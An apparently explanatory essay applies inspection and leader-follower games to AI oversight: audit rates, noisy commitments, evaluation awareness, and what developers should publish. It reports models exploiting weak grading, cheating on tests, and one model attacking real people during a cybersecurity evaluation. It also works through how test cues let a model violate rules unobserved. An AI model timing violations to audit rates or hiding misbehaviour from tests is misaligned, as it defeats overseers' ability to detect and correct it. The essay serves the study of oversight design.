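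MAGIC's defender may have learned what its judge overlooks, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Self-RedTeam's defender trained with a different judge and shows a similar gap in the same two tests (4.7% and 19.4%). GPT-4o may count more borderline answers as harmful. To check whether the defender was exploiting one judge's quirks, Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge. It still improved on most measures when the original judge tested it, which makes such exploitation less likely but wouldn't reveal a mistake that both judges make.

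### One attacker in place of all attackers

In the theorems the attacker can send any prompt at all. In training, a single model has to stand in for everyone who might attack the system after release. Majumdar and Chavan work out what would make repeated testing and repair enough. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, each round of testing finds any given unrepaired attack with probability at least *ε*, every attack found gets repaired, and repairs last. Then the chance that any attack still works after *t* rounds is at most

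*N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*.

With a million possible attacks and an *ε* of 1%, about 1,700 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none is left. If *ε* is 0.01%, the same assurance takes about 170,000 rounds.

Training can violate both of the main assumptions. An attacker that settles on one tactic may have almost no chance of finding other kinds of attack, so *ε* is close to zero for those attacks however often that tactic succeeds. If the defender forgets old attacks, its repairs do not last. More varied attackers and a store of old attacks should help, but Majumdar and Chavan note that greater measured diversity doesn't prove that every attack keeps a real chance of being found.

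The set of possible attacks can also grow, for instance as models accept longer conversations or gain new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that testing and repair can then eventually stop each attack but still leave some other attack working at every moment.

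## Monitoring a model that may work against its overseers

AI control means planning oversight on the assumption that the model may be working against it. Like a tax office or a nuclear inspector, a developer who plans this way can check only part of what the other side does.

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party keeps to agreed rules that it may have an interest in breaking. Game theorists have studied these games since the 1960s, first for arms control treaties, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the many uses that followed. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes them from quality control, where faults are accidental and not timed to avoid the inspector. A model's honest mistakes are a quality control problem. Audits can find them, but announcing more audits will not make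 them rarer. A model that chooses when to break the rules may respond to the audit rate, so the overseer may be able to deter it.

### One game, solved three ways

Suppose a model works through a series of tasks. On each one it either complies with the overseer's rules or violates them, for instance by sabotaging the work, and the overseer either audits the task or doesn't. For now, an audit always reveals a violation. The payoffs are invented, with the overseer's first:

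| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | −1, 0 | −2, −9 |
| **No audit** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

An audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1. A violation lowers it by a further 10 if it goes unnoticed, but only by a further 1 if an audit catches it. The model gains 1 from an unnoticed violation and loses 9 from one that is caught, perhaps because the developer would then retrain or withdraw the model.

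In the audit game at the start, the overseer did better by skipping the audit whatever the other player did. Here the overseer does better by auditing only if the model violates. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the overseer always audits, the model complies, so the overseer stops auditing. The model then violates, and the overseer starts auditing again.

If the players choose at the same time, each has to randomise in a way that leaves the other indifferent. Let *p* be the probability of an audit and *q* the probability of a violation. The model gets 0 from complying, and from violating it gets

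−9*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 10*p*,

so it is indifferent when *p* is 1/10. The overseer gets −(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = −1 − *q* from auditing and −10*q* from not auditing. These are equal when *q* is 1/9, and the overseer's payoff is then −10/9, or about −1.11.

Now suppose the overseer announces an audit rate and sticks to it. The model violates whenever the rate is below 10% and complies whenever it is above 10%. At 11%, the overseer's only loss is from auditing, so its payoff is −0.11. By lowering the rate toward 10%, it can get as close to −0.1 as it likes.

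An overseer that assumes nothing about the model's aims has to plan for the action that would hurt it most. If it audits at rate *p*, its payoff is −*p* when the model complies and −2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = −10 + 8*p* when the model violates. Violation is worse for the overseer at every audit rate, and it does the least harm when *p* is 1. The overseer therefore audits everything, which guarantees it a payoff of at least −2.

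| | Audit rate | Violation rate | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose at once** | 10% | 11% | −1.11 |
| **Overseer announces the rate** | Just over 10% | 0% | About −0.1 |
| **No assumption about the model's aims** | 100% | Anything | At least −2 |

The overseer audits at almost the same rate whether or not it announces that rate in advance, but the model violates on one task in nine when the rate is unannounced and on none when it is announced. Without an announcement, the two sides move simultaneously, and the overseer audits only because the model sometimes violates. If violations became any rarer, auditing would no longer be worthwhile and the overseer would stop. An overseer bound by its announcement keeps auditing even though the model never violates.

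In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) first solved an inspection game by letting the inspector announce a mixed strategy. He argued that the inspected party could not do the same, because it had already promised to comply and could hardly announce that it might break its word. This is a good reason to treat the overseer as the natural leader in AI oversight, since a model that announced it would sabotage a fraction of its tasks would soon be taken out of use.

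*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises the result to games with two strategies on each side and the same circular pattern of preferences. If the leader prefers compliance at the critical audit rate, it commits to the same rate as in the simultaneous game, and the follower complies. The leader gains and the follower's payoff stays the same. In the example, the overseer gains about 1, while the model gets 0 on average in both versions of the game.

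The effect of a heavier penalty also depends on whether the overseer commits first. If the model loses 99 instead of 9 when caught, the critical audit rate falls to 1%. In the simultaneous game, however, the model still violates on one task in nine and the overseer still gets −1.11, because the violation rate depends only on the overseer's payoffs. Tsebelis reached this conclusion about crime in *Penalty has no impact on crime* (1990), cited in Andreozzi's *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (2010). An overseer who commits first does benefit, because deterring violations now lowers its payoff by only about 0.01 per task.

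### Audits that make mistakes

Suppose next that an audit catches only half of all violations. A violation then succeeds unless the overseer audits the task and the audit works, which has probability *p*/2. The model's average payoff from violating is

−9*p*/2 + (1 − *p*/2) = 1 − 5*p*,

so the overseer has to audit at least 20% of tasks, twice as many as before. In general, if audits catch a share *b* of violations, the critical rate is 1/(10*b*). Once *b* falls below one in ten, even auditing everything fails to deter the model.

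If the overseer still loses 10 on top of the audit when an audit misses a violation, its payoff in the simultaneous game also doubles, to −2.22. Its worst-case guarantee falls much more. An overseer who audits everything gets −2 from half of the violations and −11 from the other half, so it can guarantee only −6.5 on average. Weaker audits therefore add about 0.1 to the overseer's loss when it deters the model, but 4.5 to its loss when it faces a model that nothing deters.

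False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a model that may be punished for complying has less reason to comply. If an audit wrongly flags a share *a* of compliant work and the same penalty follows, complying pays the model −9*ap*, and the critical rate becomes

1/(10*b* − 9*a*).

If audits catch half of all violations and wrongly flag 20% of compliant work, the overseer has to audit 31% of tasks. If audits flag compliant work as often as they flag violations, no audit rate is high enough. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections with false alarms and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies when the inspector announces the procedure.

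### What the overseer has to know about the model

The announced rate, like the review schedule aimed at an attacker who prefers coding, works only if the overseer has estimated the other side's payoffs correctly. A developer chooses the training rewards, but the trained model's behaviour in deployment may reflect different payoffs.

Let *g* be the model's gain from an unnoticed violation. If audits never miss anything, the critical rate is *g*/(*g* + 9). An overseer that believes *g* is 1 might announce a rate of 11%. If *g* is really 2, the critical rate is 18%, so the model violates every time. The overseer then gets −9.12, when it could have guaranteed −2.

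The overseer can guard against this error at a fairly small loss by auditing more often. Auditing 20% of tasks instead of 11% lowers the overseer's payoff by only 0.09 per task and deters any model whose gain is below 2.25. Auditing 50% deters any model whose gain is below 9, but the overseer gets −6 if the model violates anyway.

The penalty must also leave the model worse off. If the model loses nothing by being caught, as may be true of one that is about to be replaced anyway, it does better by violating at any audit rate below 100%.

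The overseer may be unsure whether it faces such a model. Let *r* be the probability that the model will violate regardless of the audit rate, and suppose that otherwise any rate above 10% deters it. The overseer's average payoff is then

−(1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(−10 + 8*p*) = −10*r* + (9*r* − 1)*p*.

This rises with *p* if *r* is above 1/9 and falls if *r* is below 1/9. An overseer who thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that nothing will deter the model should therefore audit everything, while one who thinks the chance is smaller should audit just enough to deter a model that can be deterred. The 1/9 threshold matches the violation rate in the simultaneous game because an audit subtracts 1 from the overseer's payoff and adds 9 if it finds a violation.

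In the theory, the model also switches from always violating to never violating as the audit rate crosses 10%. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between a strict and a lenient inspection group according to their record. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, and a simple model of people who respond imperfectly to incentives explained the difference. A language model might well respond gradually too. If 5% of tasks still contained violations at an audit rate of 11%, the overseer's payoff would be −0.56, which is about five times as bad as the theory predicts but still better than the −1.11 of the simultaneous game.

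### Keeping the promise

As in the first audit game, the announcement has to be binding. Von Stengel notes that without the power to commit, the inspector would stop inspecting as soon as the other side complied, because each audit would then reduce the inspector's payoff by 1 and find nothing.

A year of clean audits is equally consistent with a trustworthy model and with one that complies only because it is audited. A manager could still reasonably argue that the model had proved trustworthy and that the reviewers would be more useful elsewhere, so a real audit team would face considerable pressure to cut back.

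One way to bind the overseer is to let a random device determine when it inspects. Maschler's inspector uses such a device in each period, and the other side can verify its probability of calling for an inspection. Von Stengel calls it a roulette wheel. For an AI system, the software that assigns tasks could make the draw, and someone outside the audit team could check that every audit it called for took place. This check matters because a short record is weak evidence of the overseer's audit rate. An overseer who audits a random 10% of tasks will go 20 tasks without an audit about 12% of the time.

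The overseer can also pay for the audits in advance. If the money is spent whether or not an audit takes place, skipping the audit saves nothing, and carrying it out is better whenever there is any chance of a violation. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) studies budgets of this kind. A contract that fined the overseer more than 1 for each missed audit would have the same effect. The overseer is also less tempted to skip audits if they are useful for something else. If finding honest mistakes is worth at least 1 per task on average, the overseer would want to carry out the audits even with a model it fully trusted.

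A fixed budget has its own weakness, however, if the other side can count the inspections. Von Stengel analyses an inspector who has a set number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. When the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain and starts violating once they run out.

Suppose an overseer has one audit for ten tasks, and the model would violate at most once, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 9. Under the best schedule, the overseer audits each of the first nine tasks with probability 1/19 and the last with probability 10/19. With probability 9/19, or 47%, the overseer uses up its audit before the last task and the model then violates safely. If the overseer instead makes a separate draw for each task, with an audit probability just above 10%, it still carries out about one audit on average, but the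 model never reaches a task that it knows to be safe. However, the number of audits then varies, with about a 7% chance of three or more, so the overseer needs some money in reserve.

An inspector normally doesn't know what happened in the periods it left unchecked, so it can't tell how many violations have already succeeded. In the same work, von Stengel proves that the inspector doesn't need this number to choose the best schedule if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violation would have gained. Otherwise, the inspector would need to know about violations it never saw.

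Reputation can also take the place of a binding promise, but how much it helps in this game depends on the kind of reputation. Levine and Fudenberg showed, as described earlier, that a patient player can do nearly as well as if it could commit to its best pure strategy. Here that strategy is to audit everything, which gives the overseer −1, barely better than −1.11. Andreozzi gets a better result for a forward-looking inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders with limited rationality. That inspector does as well as if it could commit to a probability of inspection, which would be worth about −0.1 in the example.

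### A game in which the model asks for oversight

*The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati, starts from a cooperative agent. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or step in. Stepping in has an effect only if the agent asks, whereas the overseer in the audit game can audit without the agent's permission. Overman and Bayati limited the human in this way to study what would lead an agent to defer when nobody can force it to.

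Their main theorem says that if the agent does at least as well by acting alone in some situation as by asking, then so does the human. This requires the game to be a potential game, meaning that a single function Φ tracks what either player gains by changing strategy alone. Write *a* for the agent's strategy and *h* for the human's. The long-run payoffs must then have the form

agent's payoff = Φ(*a*, *h*) + *U*(*h*),

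human's payoff = Φ(*a*, *h*) + *W*(*a*).

The theorem also assumes that *W* doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting alone, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. In the proof, the switch leaves *U* unchanged, so if the agent doesn't lose by switching, Φ can't have fallen. Since *W* hasn't fallen either, the human doesn't lose.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one that subtracts a large amount for an unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of strategies exists, one such pair uses the least oversight, and neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy without giving up safety. If each correction causes a loss of at most *ε* on the original task, the total loss is at most *ε*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor.

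The researchers first tested the idea on a small grid. An agent learned a route to a goal, and they then placed lava across the route in three places. The human in the simulation could recognise lava but didn't know the way, and could only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, and in the end each player intervened on about 28% of steps.

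The second test used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with 30 of them held back for testing. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned separately, one as the agent and the other as the human. At risky points, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. Two models that share a reward can therefore learn to coordinate, but no people took part, and a busy person might not step in as reliably.

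Neither test gave the agent a reason to avoid oversight, and the theorem's conditions largely rule such a reason out. The audit game can't meet those conditions. Suppose the overseer audits and the model complies, and then one player at a time switches to the choice with the higher payoff. The overseer gains 1 by dropping the audit, the model gains 1 by violating, the overseer gains 8 by auditing again, and the model gains 9 by complying. Both players are then back at their original choices, but Φ would have risen by 19, which is impossible because a function has only one value for each pair of choices.

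The conflict is sharper in a zero-sum game. If the agent ever gained by acting alone, the human would be worse off and the theorem's conclusion would be false. The theorem's conditions can therefore hold only if the agent never gains by acting alone, and such an agent posed little risk to begin with.

Overman and Bayati allow for small differences between the players' rewards. If the rewards agree except for a private part of at most *k* per step, then when the agent switches to acting alone and is no worse off, the human loses at most 4*k*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor. In a further test on the grid, the two players had different penalties for asking and overseeing and still learned to avoid all violations. But the bound grows quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a private part of only 0.1 per step allows a loss of 40, when the penalty for stepping into lava was 50. If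 a model's aims were opposed to the human's, their rewards would differ by far more than 0.1 per step.

As Overman and Bayati suggest, a developer can treat the conditions as a design specification and build the shared reward into training. In their set-up, the system that proposes actions is frozen, and a separately trained part decides when to ask. The frozen system can itself be dangerous, as the one that walked through lava was, as long as that separate part shares the human's aims. If the untrusted model decides when to ask, a shared reward in training doesn't guarantee that it will share the human's aims afterwards, so the overseer needs audits that take place whether or not the model asks for them.

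## Which order real deployment follows, and what each side can see

Committing first changes the other side's behaviour only if the other side sees the commitment. In the opening audit game, the overseer got 2 instead of 1 by committing to an audit, because the column player saw the commitment and worked. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that none of this advantage remains if the follower's view of the commitment is even slightly unreliable.

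### A slightly unreliable view

Suppose the overseer irrevocably chooses to skip or audit, and the column player gets a report of that choice that is wrong 1% of the time. A column player who is certain the overseer chose to audit will treat a report of "skip" as a mistake and work anyway. The overseer can then skip and get 3 instead of 2, so auditing with certainty cannot be part of an equilibrium. A column player who is certain the overseer chose to skip will likewise ignore a report of "audit" and shirk, and the overseer does best to skip. Skip and shirk is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and the overseer gets 1, the same as if nobody had moved first.

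Bagwell's own example is equivalent to the audit game. Its payoffs are higher, but each player gains or loses exactly as much by switching actions as in the audit game. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) solves Bagwell's example by computer.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader-follower outcome when the noise is small. In the audit game, let *ε* be the chance that the report is wrong. The overseer audits with probability 1 − *ε*, and the column player always works after a report of "audit". After a report of "skip", the column player works with probability

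(1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*),

which is about 49% if *ε* is 0.01. A report of "skip" is then equally likely to be a true report of a rare skip or a false report of a common audit, so the column player is indifferent. Because the column player works less often after such a report, the overseer no longer gains by skipping. Its average payoff is

2 − *ε*/(1 − 2*ε*),

or 1.99 with 1% noise and 1.88 with 10%.

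The bad equilibrium still exists, and so does a third, in which the overseer hardly ever audits and gets about 1.01 when the noise is 1%. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two theories of how players settle on one of several equilibria, and their combined theory selects the good one. Turocy calculates that the good equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time.

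Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on 120 economics students, using a game with the same incentives as the audit game. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose the equivalent of auditing in the first round, and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Experienced players' behaviour was therefore much closer to van Damme and Hurkens's prediction than to Bagwell's, though noise made a difference at the start. When followers could see the choice perfectly, 14 of 20 leaders chose the equivalent of auditing in the last round. Huck and Müller suspect that some of the others were bored.

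Charging the follower to observe the leader can remove the leader's advantage, just as noise can. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to look, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it saw nothing, because a follower who is sure what it would find has no reason to pay. The advantage returns if players respond imperfectly to incentives. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the follower can choose how precise a view to buy. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, except for unusual payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately persists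 when a little noise is added.

So noise makes commitment less dependable, but not worthless. Even in the good equilibrium, however, the overseer gets only about 2, the value of the best pure commitment. To get 2.5, the overseer needs the column player to see the audit rate, which is harder to observe than a single decision. A column player who is certain that the rate is 51% will attribute a run of skipped audits to chance, which leaves the overseer free to lower the rate.

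### Being watched some of the time

Korzhyk and colleagues model a different kind of doubt, in which the defender doesn't know whether the attacker has seen its schedule. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker either sees it perfectly, with some probability, or learns nothing about it. The game is leader-follower if that probability is 1 and simultaneous if it is 0. They prove that a schedule that is an equilibrium choice in both of those games is also one at every probability in between. Many security games have such a schedule.

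In the audit game the two solutions differ, so the probability matters. Suppose the overseer audits just over half the time, and column players who can't see the rate expect this and work. The overseer gets about 2.5. If it secretly stopped auditing, it would get 3 from a column player who couldn't see the rate and 1 from one who could. With a probability *v* of being seen, its average would be

3 − 2*v*,

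which is below 2.5 if *v* is above one quarter. The overseer then has a reason to keep auditing, and even the column players who see nothing can rely on it. If *v* is below one quarter, the overseer does better by skipping, everyone shirks and it gets 1.

The threshold is far lower in the game between the overseer and the untrusted model, because a violation there hurts the overseer much more than an audit does. If the overseer stopped auditing, it would save about 0.1 per task but lose 10 whenever the model noticed and broke the rules. A 1% chance that the model sees the true audit rate is therefore enough to keep the overseer auditing.

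These thresholds assume that whoever sees the rate sees it clearly. In Bagwell's game, the follower always gets a report but can always dismiss it as an error. A follower who occasionally gets a clear view can't dismiss what they see that way. An overseer who wants others to believe in its audits may therefore gain more from occasional reliable checks of its records than from constant unreliable reports, provided the other side learns the results before acting.

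### Who leads at each stage

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also covers monitoring during training. With reward design and the move to a new model added, there are five stages, and the developer leads at some and follows at others:

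| Stage | Who leads | What is fixed | Who can study it | Who can still revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward design and training** | Developer | The reward | The training algorithm, through the scores | The algorithm changes the weights at every step; the developer can change the reward |
| **Testing before release** | Model | The weights | The developer and invited testers | The developer can change the tests, retrain or cancel the release |
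| **Release** | Developer | The released model and its safeguards | Anyone with access | Outsiders |
| **Operation** | Developer against outsiders; model against the developer | The safeguards until the next update, and the weights | Outsiders study the safeguards; the developer studies the model's work | Outsiders at any time; the developer at each update |
| **Next version** | The old model and its attackers | The record of what they did | The developer | The developer |

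During training, the model doesn't need to see the reward the way the column player had to see the audit rate. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights directly, so Bagwell's problem hardly arises. But the algorithm uses the scores that attempts actually received, including mistaken ones, rather than what the developer meant to reward.

Testing reverses the order. The weights are now fixed, and testers, like someone attacking a finished safeguard, can study the results of one test before designing the next. They can often see more than an attacker can, such as the model's internal states. Within each test, however, the model replies after reading the test, so the same weights can produce one reply when a situation looks like a test and another when it looks like ordinary use.

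A developer's choices are fixed when it releases a model, and others can then respond to them. The developer can commit to more than one set of safeguards for the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The general public can therefore study Fable's safeguards by using it, but only approved organisations can study those of Mythos.

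A developer can revise the safeguards on a hosted model while it is in operation, but not on a model whose weights it has published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, says the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. An attacker who reads this learns that the safeguards will probably become more permissive in some places.

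During operation, the developer moves first against outsiders, but it can set the audit rate after the model's weights are fixed. Deterrence is still possible, because fixed weights can contain a rule for responding to different audit rates, such as "comply if the audit rate is above 10%". A follower's strategy in a leader-follower game is a complete rule of this kind, with a response to each possible commitment. If training has produced such a rule, the model will respond to the rate the developer chooses, provided that information about the rate reaches the model and the rule treats it as true.

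When the developer builds the next version, it can study what the old model and its attackers did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. It also reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The developer is the follower here, but it becomes the leader again as soon as it sets the new model's reward.

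### What a model can learn about its overseer

A model can learn about audits from its training data or from what it reads during a task. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may well include some of the many published safety documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has an appendix describing in detail how the company monitors internal use of its models, including the important limitations of that monitoring. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, so at least one model has read a version of the overseer's plan.

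A developer who publishes an audit policy commits first against later models, which could learn what the developer checks if they are trained on the policy, and against any current model that can look it up. A model trained before the policy was published can encounter it only in instructions, search results or other text in a task, and reading it there doesn't change the model's weights. If a model never encounters the policy, the policy is effectively secret from that model.

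A model that reads the policy usually can't verify it. The developer writes the model's instructions and could put any audit rate in them. Even a sincere policy may not match practice, as a report by the evaluation group METR suggests. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

The developer has a much better view of the model than the model has of the developer. It can read the model's actions and written reasoning, usually with the help of another AI system. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

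### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its suspicion, that it is being tested. It matters because the developer tests the model to predict what it will do in use, and that prediction assumes that the model's rule treats testing and use alike.

An invented example shows how badly this assumption can fail. Take the model from the earlier monitoring game, which complies whenever it puts the chance of being caught above 10%. Suppose a fifth of its tasks are tests, which catch every violation, and nobody checks the rest. If the model can't tell which tasks are tests, it puts the chance of being caught at 20% on every task, so it always complies.

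Now suppose that some cue, such as an implausibly convenient password, appears in 90% of tests and 5% of real tasks. A task without the cue has less than a 3% chance of being a test, and the model breaks the rules on every task without it. The developer sees violations in 10% of tests, but the model breaks the rules in 95% of real tasks.

The developer can prevent this without making the tests perfectly realistic. If the developer removes the cue from enough tests that only half still have it, a task without the cue has about a 12% chance of being a test, and the model complies everywhere again. Training that penalises violations mainly in recognisable tests could also produce the rule of complying only when the cue appears, without the model calculating any of this.

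Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart. In the invented example, the difference between 90% and 5% mattered.

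A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. For Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had influenced what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that the card gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations.

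Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, describe a study at OpenAI that compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what a test was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

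In a smaller experiment, a model behaved better when told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of a scenario built to tempt models into cheating. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the scenario belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The results, which peralice calls very tentative, are compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the line hints at what the test is for as well as revealing that it is a test.

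The same post gives an example of the broken step. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a set of such scenarios, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and overall it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer who had seen only the first result would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

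Models also make the reverse mistake of treating reality as a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. When a model writes that it suspects a test, the suspicion may therefore be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause.

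Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such a model has shown that it will misbehave in some circumstances, and it may be wrong about when it is in them. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing.

The most direct remedy is to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two. The comparison works for decisions that come up often, but it can't establish how a model would act in a rare situation where a single violation would be catastrophic, because there may be no real cases to compare with.

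### What to publish and what to hide

Audits deter a model only if it knows about them, but a test is most informative when the model doesn't know it is being tested. A developer can achieve both aims by publishing how often it tests and hiding which tasks are tests, as in the audit game. If the model can recognise a test, the effect is the same as if it had seen the random draw that decides which tasks are audited.

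*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies games like this, in which the attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others. A developer could, for example, announce how many reviewers it has and what share of tasks they check, but not how it assigns reviewers to tasks. It should probably also withhold the exact text of its tests, since later models might train on that text and learn to recognise similar tests.

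Secrecy can slow an attacker down, which is the argument for hiding more. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual as evidence that attackers gather much of their planning information from public sources. But secrecy helps much less against the adaptive attackers described earlier, who can learn by trying. The delay is most useful when the developer needs a few days to fix a known weakness.

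A safeguard can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. If the overseer in the monitoring game secretly raised its audit rate from 10% to 20%, it would catch twice as many violations, but the model would break the rules as often as before. Announcing the rate would deter that model, but announcing it is much less attractive against an attacker with nothing to lose, who could use the information and would not be deterred.

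Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the safeguards work or that the developer uses them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, reviewers who rely on a developer's own account can't establish whether that account is accurate.

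A developer can give outsiders more access without making everything public. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to place some of its staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to assess the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team will report to both the company and the public. A similar arrangement for audits could let an outside team inspect the confidential records and publish only whether the developer had kept to its stated rate. Attackers would learn little they could use, and a later model trained on the published findings would have better grounds for believing the rate than the developer's word alone.
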